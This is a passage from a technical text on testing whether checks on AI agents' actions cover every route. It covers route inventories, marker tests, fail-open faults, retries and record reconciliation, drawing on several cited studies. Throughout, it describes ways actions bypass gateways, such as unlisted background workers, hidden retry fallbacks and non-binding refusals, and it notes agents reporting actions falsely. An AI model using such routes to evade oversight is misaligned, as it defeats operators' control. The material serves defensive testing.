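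Adam and colleagues tried this on three recorded sessions, each with a harmless and a harmful version. Static analysis alone blocked all three harmful versions but also blocked a harmless version. With the sandboxes, the system gave the right result in all six cases. This is a small demonstration on one tool server, and the researchers chose the cases.

SoundGate's linter ignores calls it cannot resolve, so it can miss a route, whereas the Brown analyser treats them conservatively and can reject a harmless tool. The conservative approach is better for an inventory, which should have an arrow from each unresolved call to every effect it might cause. For a shell command, however, that means arrows to almost everything, so the analysis is no longer very informative.

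Adam and colleagues expect more false rejections for tools written in Python and JavaScript, which are common in AI software but harder to analyse reliably than Rust. Their analyser also stops at shell commands, databases and web services, because the code that produces the effect is not part of the tool. Some tools are proprietary or run on someone else's server, so the operator may have no code to analyse. Even when the tool's developer supplies an analysis, the operator needs evidence that the server is running the analysed code. The researchers suggest providing this evidence through remote attestation, in which special hardware certifies which program is running.

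Code analysis can also miss a route outside the code being analyzed. In the running example, scanning the harness and its tools would not reveal the background worker, because nothing in their code refers to it.

### An inventory that was wrongly marked complete

*Matoi* (Wang, 2026) tested what happens when an inventory omits a route. The experiment used scripted requests instead of a language model, but the gateway, the workers and the programs that wrote to the databases were real processes. The effects were adding a revision to a document, granting access to a document and queuing a notification.

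Eight configurations were each run 45 times with various request schedules and arrangements of checks. A planning program received the inventory and accepted or refused the deployment. A separate program that knew all the real routes determined whether the checks covered them.

| Configuration | Runs | Runs with all routes covered | Runs refused | Unauthorised writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three sound configurations | 135 | 135 | 0 | 0 |
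| No check able to rule and write in a single step | 45 | 0 | 45 | 33 |
| Check failed to activate | 45 | 0 | 45 | 33 |
| Unchecked writer, listed in the inventory | 45 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Inventory marked incomplete | 45 | 0 | 45 | 69 |
| Inventory wrongly marked complete | 45 | 0 | 0 | 45 |

The last column counts individual writes, not runs. The experiment continued after each refusal to see what would happen, so an operator who heeded the refusals would have avoided the writes in the middle four rows.

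In the last row, a hidden program wrote directly to a database. The inventory omitted this program but was marked complete, and the planner accepted the deployment in all 45 runs. Those runs produced 45 unauthorised writes in total, though not necessarily one in each run.

The inventory marked incomplete led to more unauthorised writes (69), but the planner refused those deployments, which would have warned the operator. With the false inventory, the operator would have received no warning, only a certificate of coverage for a system with an open route.

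Adding checks on the listed routes did not help. Wang compared three arrangements: checks only at the programs that make the final write, checks at every available point, and the smallest set of checks that covered the listed routes. All three accepted the false inventory. In the sound configurations, none of the three let an unauthorised write through, but checking at every available point took 291 checks, compared with 117 for each of the other two.

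The 45 failures out of 45 come from one deliberately built fault that Wang repeated, so they are not a failure rate for real deployments. The preprint has also not been peer reviewed. Its main result hardly needs statistics, since no planner can place a check on a route that is missing from its input. The experiment was not designed to measure how often real inventories omit a route.

### Searching for omissions

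Operators can reduce the risk by comparing lists of routes from independent sources. Code analysis gives one list, and others can come from the network configuration, a payment provider's record of active keys, or a database's record of the accounts that have written to it. Any route that appears in only one list needs an explanation.

The overlap between two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many routes are missing from both. Suppose one list has 12 routes, another has 10, and eight appear in both. The second list contains two thirds of the routes in the first. If it contains two thirds of all routes, there are 15 in total (10 ÷ 2/3). The two lists together contain 14, so about one is missing from both. This calculation assumes that a route missing from one list is no more likely than any other to be missing from the second. But a forgotten worker may well be missing from both, so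 the true number of omissions is probably higher.

Zhu and Wang consider the strongest evidence to be records from both ends of a path combined: build or routing data that show how requests reach the check, and receipts from the service where the effect occurs. A receipt that matches no listed route reveals an omission, but only after the effect has occurred. Deliberately trying to bypass the checks on the running system can reveal an omission earlier. After finding a missing route, the operator has to add it, issue a new version of the inventory and repeat the graph test, because the earlier test did not cover that route.

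## Testing a deployed system for unchecked actions

An inventory of routes describes how an operator believes a system is connected, but the deployed system may differ. The operator can check by attempting a forbidden but harmless action over each listed route and looking for the effect at the route's destination. The operator should run these tests on a system it owns, with destinations it controls.

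### One marker per route

In the running example, the coding agent may send data to one approved address only. The operator sets up a test server that the rule does not approve and tries to send it a marker, a short random string with no other meaning. Each attempt uses a new marker, so a string that arrives identifies the attempt that sent it. For each route, the operator then takes these steps:

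1. Write down the versions of the harness, the checks, the policy and the inventory, and the expected result.
2. Disable the check in a copy of the system, send a marker by the route and confirm that it reaches the test server.
3. In the deployed system, with the check on, attempt the same action with a new marker from the agent's own process and with its own credentials.
4. Wait as long as the slowest component on the route needs, then search the test server for the marker.
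5. Search the check's log for the same marker.
6. Send another marker to the approved address, to confirm that permitted work still gets through.

Step 2 is a positive control, a trial in which the effect should occur. Without it, a missing marker might mean only that the test was broken.

Step 3 requires the agent's real process because a tester's own terminal may use a different account, keys and network rules. A small script can send the tool call to the harness in place of the model, which might decline to contact an unfamiliar server and leave the route untested.

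The waiting time in step 4 matters most for background workers. To test the route through the shared folder, the operator has the agent's shell put a marker file and the test server's address in the folder, then looks for the marker on the server after the nightly upload. If the only check is at the agent's network boundary, the marker reaches the server without being recorded in the boundary's log.

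The destination and the log together give five possible results:

| Marker at the test server? | Entry in the check's log | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Refused | The check stopped this attempt |
| No | None | Inconclusive: another control may have stopped it, or the attempt never started |
| Yes | None | The route is unmediated |
| Yes | Allowed | The check received the action, but its rule is wrong |
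| Yes | Refused | The verdict was not binding, or a retry took another route |

An operator who looked only for "refused" entries would count the last row as a success.

Some actions are too dangerous to attempt even once. *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (2026) describes a gateway that must never operate the medical devices it reads from. Its test wraps the component that communicates with the devices in code that counts attempted operations, and compares fingerprints of the devices' state before and after each request. The requests include valid, invalid and unknown tool calls. Where a payment provider offers a test mode, a similar trial is possible without moving money.

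### Confirming that the test can fail

Singh and Srinivasa, who measured uploads from the servers' receipts, report a case where the positive control failed. They tested two security products with a planted instruction to change a protected file. The file stayed unchanged under both the restrictive and the permissive settings, so the test gave no evidence that the restrictions had prevented anything.

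The search at the destination can also miss an effect. In another of their experiments, the automatic search found five encoded copies of a secret in the receipts, and a separate decoding step later found three more. Two of these three came from guarded runs that had originally been counted as harmless. The operator should therefore run the positive control through the same encoding, compression and file format as the route.

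Looking in the wrong place causes the same error. In some tests of ZeroGate, Wang took a "not found" reply from the service that recorded writes as evidence that a write had not happened. The service would have given the same reply if the write had succeeded but had not been recorded. For the 4,800 successful writes, Wang downloaded the stored files with a separate tool and compared their contents with the requests.

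Disabling protections one at a time shows whether a set of tests would detect their loss. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) did this with OPCP, a program that controls an agent's calls to outside services and can replace one service with another. Each of the five changes tried caused at least one of the 43 tests to fail, though some caused only a few failures. Four tests failed when OPCP ignored refusals of authority, and two failed when it lost its record of completed requests.

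Khan similarly introduced five small errors into SoundGate's rules. Tests that submitted one request at a time found four of them. The fifth could have an effect only if a decision and a cancellation arrived together. A tool that tries the possible orderings of simultaneous requests found it. Tests that never send simultaneous requests would miss such errors.

### Breaking the check on purpose

A check that normally works may let everything through when it crashes. For each fault below, the operator sends one forbidden marker and one permitted marker while the fault lasts. If the check fails open, the forbidden marker arrives. If it fails closed, neither marker arrives and the agent receives an error.

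| Fault | Failing open | Failing closed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the check | The harness or network sends requests without it | Requests get an error and nothing leaves |
| Delay its answer past the caller's time limit | The caller stops waiting and acts | The caller stops waiting and does not act, even if an approval arrives later |
| Make it return an error or an unreadable answer | The caller treats the answer as permission | The caller treats the answer as a refusal |
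| Restart it while an action is under way | It forgets a rejection, a cancellation or a completed payment, and the action goes ahead | It reloads its records before accepting requests and holds whatever it cannot resolve |
| Overload it | Excess requests skip the check | Excess requests wait up to a fixed limit and then get a refusal |

These tests are best run on a copy of the system or during a maintenance window, because failing closed interrupts legitimate work. The operator should also keep watching the test server after ending each fault, because a harness may have stored the forbidden request and may retry it by another route.

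For the delay test, Khan set a limit of half a second on held actions. A timer rejected any action not approved in time, and a later valid approval did not revive it. Khan also sent SoundGate about 180,000 malformed inputs of eight kinds, and none caused it to release an action. SoundGate still answered a valid request after each kind, so a crash does not explain the absence of releases.

The result of a restart depends on when it happens. *KedgeFlow* (2026), which describes a control layer for companies' agents, identifies five intervals in which a crash leaves different evidence:

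- after the gateway uses up an approval, but before it obtains a credential for the target;
- after it obtains the credential, but before the final authorisation;
- after the authorisation, but before it contacts the target;
- after contact, but before it learns the outcome;
- after it learns the outcome, but before it saves it.

The list comes from reading the code, not from crash experiments, but an operator can use it to choose when to kill the process. In all five cases, KedgeFlow's rule is to leave the approval used up, because a surviving process may still send the request even if the record shows that nothing has gone out yet.

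SoundGate can save its decisions to a log. When Khan killed it during a run and restarted it, it refused to repeat an action it had released before the crash. It does not save actions still awaiting a decision, so a program has to resubmit them, and SoundGate holds them again. If a crash cuts off the last log entry, SoundGate skips that entry. Damage earlier in the log prevents SoundGate from starting. This stops all work until someone repairs the file, but it keeps SoundGate from running with an incomplete record of past refusals.

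An overload test should also count the actions that are permitted, because a check may let through more than its limit when many requests arrive together. Wang had eight processes each present a different approval against a shared limit of three, and the gate admitted exactly three.

### Retries, resumed runs and parallel work

A single attempt on each route will not reveal defects that appear only when the system repeats an action or does several at once.

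**Retries.** After a lost reply, an agent may repeat a payment that has already gone through. To test for this, the operator has the test server accept a permitted marker and withhold its reply, then counts how many copies arrive. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* compared four policies for handling such faults, using a ledger of effects kept outside the system under test. A policy that tried another service after every error caused a duplicate in all 50 trials of each of three faults that occurred after the effect. Another policy, OPCP, stopped and reported the outcome as unknown, and no duplicates occurred. When a timeout occurred before the effect, however, retrying was harmless, and OPCP left all 50 requests undone. The software cannot distinguish a timeout before the effect from one after it, so the operator has to decide whether a duplicate or an undone request is worse.

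**Resumed runs.** The same study killed a process at three moments and restarted it with a different service as its first choice. All 60 runs eventually reported success, but 25 had produced the effect twice.

| Moment of the crash | Records in memory only | Records on disk, service rejects repeats | Records on disk, service accepts repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the effect | 0 of 10 duplicated | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
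| After the effect, before the reply | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| After the reply, before the caller received it | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The counts come from scripted faults, so they do not estimate how often duplicates occur in practice. A test of a resumed run must still count effects at the destination, because all 60 runs produced the same "success" message.

To test parallel calls, the operator starts two branches. One waits for approval, and the other tries to send a marker, which also needs approval, to a test server. The server should receive nothing during the wait or after a rejection. If a rejected marker arrives, the workflow has the sibling leak that Khan found in five agent frameworks.

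Besides running the shared-folder test, the operator should stop the gateway and let each scheduled background job run. A job that can still reach the test server has a route that bypasses the gateway.

Before anyone wraps a new tool, the operator can try to send a forbidden marker with it. If the kernel restricts the network, the attempt should fail with an error. If the marker arrives, the system depends on developers remembering to wrap every tool.

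A passed test applies only to the configuration that passed, so the operator should repeat the affected tests after any of these changes:

- a new tool, plugin, tool server or subagent;
- a new or replaced credential, or a wider permission on an old one;
- an update to the harness, gateway, operating system or workflow software;
- a change to a network rule, a hook pattern, a time limit or the policy;
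- a new scheduled job, or a new program that acts on files the agent can write.

Changing only the model does not open a new route, but it may change which routes the agent uses and how often. Coverage estimates from the old model's traffic therefore no longer apply.

### ZeroGate's tests for operators

Wang proposes acceptance tests for a company that is about to put a gate like ZeroGate into service. A trial period in which the gate only records its verdicts can reveal missing connections, but it cannot show that the gate would prevent an effect. Wang therefore advises testing the deployed network and credentials when enforcement begins, and not merely switching the gate from recording to blocking. The operator should:

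- call the destination directly with the credentials the agent actually has;
- stop the gate;
- confirm that no other worker can carry out the protected operation.

A company may want an emergency route for when the gate is down. Wang accepts one if it needs its own authorisation, has a defined scope and leaves a record. A fallback hidden in ordinary retry code defeats the gate's purpose, because it sends the request unchecked after several failed attempts to reach the gate. The test with the gate stopped should therefore last longer than the full series of retries.

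The proposal also covers lost contact with the approval service, outdated policy data, storage failures, full queues, crashes, lost replies and clock errors. The company sets limits in advance on how long a refusal may take and how much unfinished work may build up, and names the person responsible for recovery. It then compares the destination's state before and after each fault, because a receipt from the gate shows only that the gate allowed the action. If the company finds an unexplained bypass, it halts the rollout until someone has investigated it.

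Wang presents these as conditions for future deployments and has not tested a deployment against them. Wang acknowledges that the research version of ZeroGate would fail the direct-call test if a hostile program held the system's shared credential.

### Matching records during normal operation

Tests with markers run on particular days, and a new route can appear between them. Continuous reconciliation instead compares records of ordinary work as they accumulate. The harness assigns each action an identifier before it starts, and this identifier is included where possible in the agent's report, the gateway's log, the system's event record and the destination's receipt. Each attempt also needs its own identifier, so that a retried payment isn't mistaken for a second one.

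Software then groups the entries by identifier and flags incomplete groups. It has to allow for delay, since a receipt may arrive minutes after the gateway's entry.

| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Gateway, system and destination agree, but the agent did not report the action | The agent's report is incomplete |
| The agent reported an action, but no other record has it | The claim is false, or the action used a channel that nobody records |
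| Gateway allowed it, but no receipt exists | The request failed, is still in transit or lost its receipt; the outcome is unknown |
| Gateway refused it, but a receipt exists | The refusal was not binding, or the action took another route |
| System and destination have it, but the gateway does not | The action bypassed the gateway, or the gateway lost the entry |
| Only the system has it | The data may have gone to a server that sends the operator no receipts |
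| Only the destination has it | An unlisted program, another machine or a person may have used the same account |
| One action has two receipts | A retry or restart repeated the effect |

Some records cannot hold the identifier. For example, an operating system that logs an encrypted connection may record only the process, address and time. The operator can match events on these details, but is more likely to pair the wrong ones when an agent makes many similar requests.

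To match an attempted action to its result, *KedgeFlow* requires a record from the target that agrees with the attempt, the original permission and the exact signed approval, and that includes a reference from the target itself. Until such a record appears, the outcome stays "unknown", even if the result looks right. For example, if an agent tries to set a server's capacity to ten and the reply gets lost, a later capacity of ten doesn't show that the attempt succeeded, because someone else may have set it. *KedgeFlow* tests this matching only with scripted replies and leaves querying real services to future work.

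Receipts from unapproved servers would be the most useful for checking the rule about the approved address, but they are also the hardest to get, because whoever runs such a server has no reason to send the company any. Checking that rule therefore requires using the system's record of outgoing connections instead.

### Estimating what two records both miss

The method that estimated missing routes from two lists can also estimate how many actions are missing from two records. Suppose that in one week the gateway recorded 180 transmissions and the operating system recorded 190, with 171 in both. Together they contain

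180 + 190 − 171 = 199

different transmissions. The gateway caught 171 of the 190 in the system's record, or 90%. If it also caught 90% of all transmissions, its 180 entries imply a total of

180 × 190 / 171 = 200

So about one transmission is missing from both records. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many of those turn up in a second catch.

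As with the lists of routes, the estimate is too low when both records miss the same things. Suppose the background worker sent another 50 files that week from a machine that neither record covers. The three counts do not change, so the estimate is still 200, but the true total is 250. The two records together contain 199 of the 250 transmissions, or about 80%, while the estimate implies that they contain 99.5%.

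Markers can correct this error, but collecting more data from the same two records would not. If the operator sends ten markers through the worker and neither record contains any, both records miss actions taken by that route, however well they agree elsewhere.

The estimate can also be too high. If the gateway mostly records one kind of traffic and the system mostly records another, the two records will overlap little, and the estimate will include many missing actions that never happened. Calculating it separately for each route and tool reduces both problems, but it still leaves out actions on any route that neither record covers.

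### What a result proves

If even one forbidden marker arrives without passing the check, that version of the system does not have complete mediation, no matter how many tests on other routes have passed.

A passed test supports the claim only for the route, configuration and conditions tried. Repeating the test doesn't cover routes missing from the list, and it adds little if the tested route behaves identically every time. Repetition is more useful where timing varies, as with parallel calls and restarts. In those cases, the rule of three puts an upper bound on the failure rate under the same conditions.

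A test needs a third result besides "passed" and "failed" for cases where evidence is missing. Singh and Srinivasa recorded the outcome as unknown rather than harmless when a run failed, its receipts were missing, or the guard had malfunctioned. In one experiment, errors in the guard's language-model judge left 12 of 80 runs without a result. Singh and Srinivasa also list effects their method would miss, including a file that changed during a run and changed back before the final inspection.

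### Why a block rate is not coverage

Security benchmarks usually report the share of attacks that had no harmful effect. That share depends on whether the model attempted the action, whether the check received it and whether the check judged it correctly. Coverage depends only on whether the check received it.

Suppose a benchmark contains 100 attacks, and the model ignores 90 and attempts the other ten, five through the HTTP tool and five through a script. If a check on the HTTP tool blocks all five it receives, the benchmark score, the share of attacks that fail, is 95%, but the check covers only 50% of the attempted actions. A check that received all ten and wrongly allowed them would have 100% coverage but a benchmark score of only 90%.

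*Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) reports "100% adversarial coverage" for a layer of software that controls agents' tool calls, because all eight test attacks failed with each of two models. With the model deepseek-chat, seven of the eight failed because the model refused, so at most one attack could have tested the software. With the other model, the software blocked five. Both results are encouraging for the model and software together, but neither measures the share of actions that the software would intercept, and a different model might refuse less often.

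Santos-Grueiro avoids this confusion by counting attempts, admissions and effects separately. Of the 400 runs with a coding agent, 73 ended because software could not interpret the model's output. Counting these as blocked attacks would have credited the gate with stopping actions that the model had not properly proposed.

"Coverage" can also refer to a system's design. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) defines a score that reaches 1 when every listed class of item has at least one enforcement, monitoring or audit path. If "network transmission" is one class, a single hook on the HTTP tool would satisfy the requirement for that class, even if the shell and the worker were unchecked. The paper warns that this score does not prove security and that only testing can show whether a control works under attack.

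### What a coverage claim should state

A company that publishes a coverage figure should give readers enough detail to repeat the tests and to tell when the figure is out of date. The table uses invented details to show what a complete claim might contain for the coding agent.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | Every transmission from the agent's machine, and every upload by the worker that the agent can influence |
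| Routes | HTTP tool, shell, scripts, and the shared folder with its worker |
| Versions | Version numbers of the harness, operating system, gateway, worker, policy and inventory, with the test date |
| Failure behaviour | If the gateway stops, returns an error or takes more than five seconds, nothing leaves; an administrator can open a logged emergency route |
| Tests | One forbidden marker and a successful positive control per route, five faults, lost replies, parallel calls and a resumed run |
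| Known gaps | The gateway does not check the content of permitted reports or traffic to the model's provider |

The rule should determine which actions are counted, so that actions that bypass the gateway stay in the total. In this example, traffic to the model's provider also leaves the machine, so the company cannot claim complete mediation until it checks that traffic or changes the rule to permit it. Routes on which a monitor only records actions need a separate label, and Wang would leave them out of any enforcement figure. If the company reports a percentage, it should also give the two counts behind it and the period they cover. It should state the source of the total as well, because a total taken from the gateway's own log would always produce 100%.
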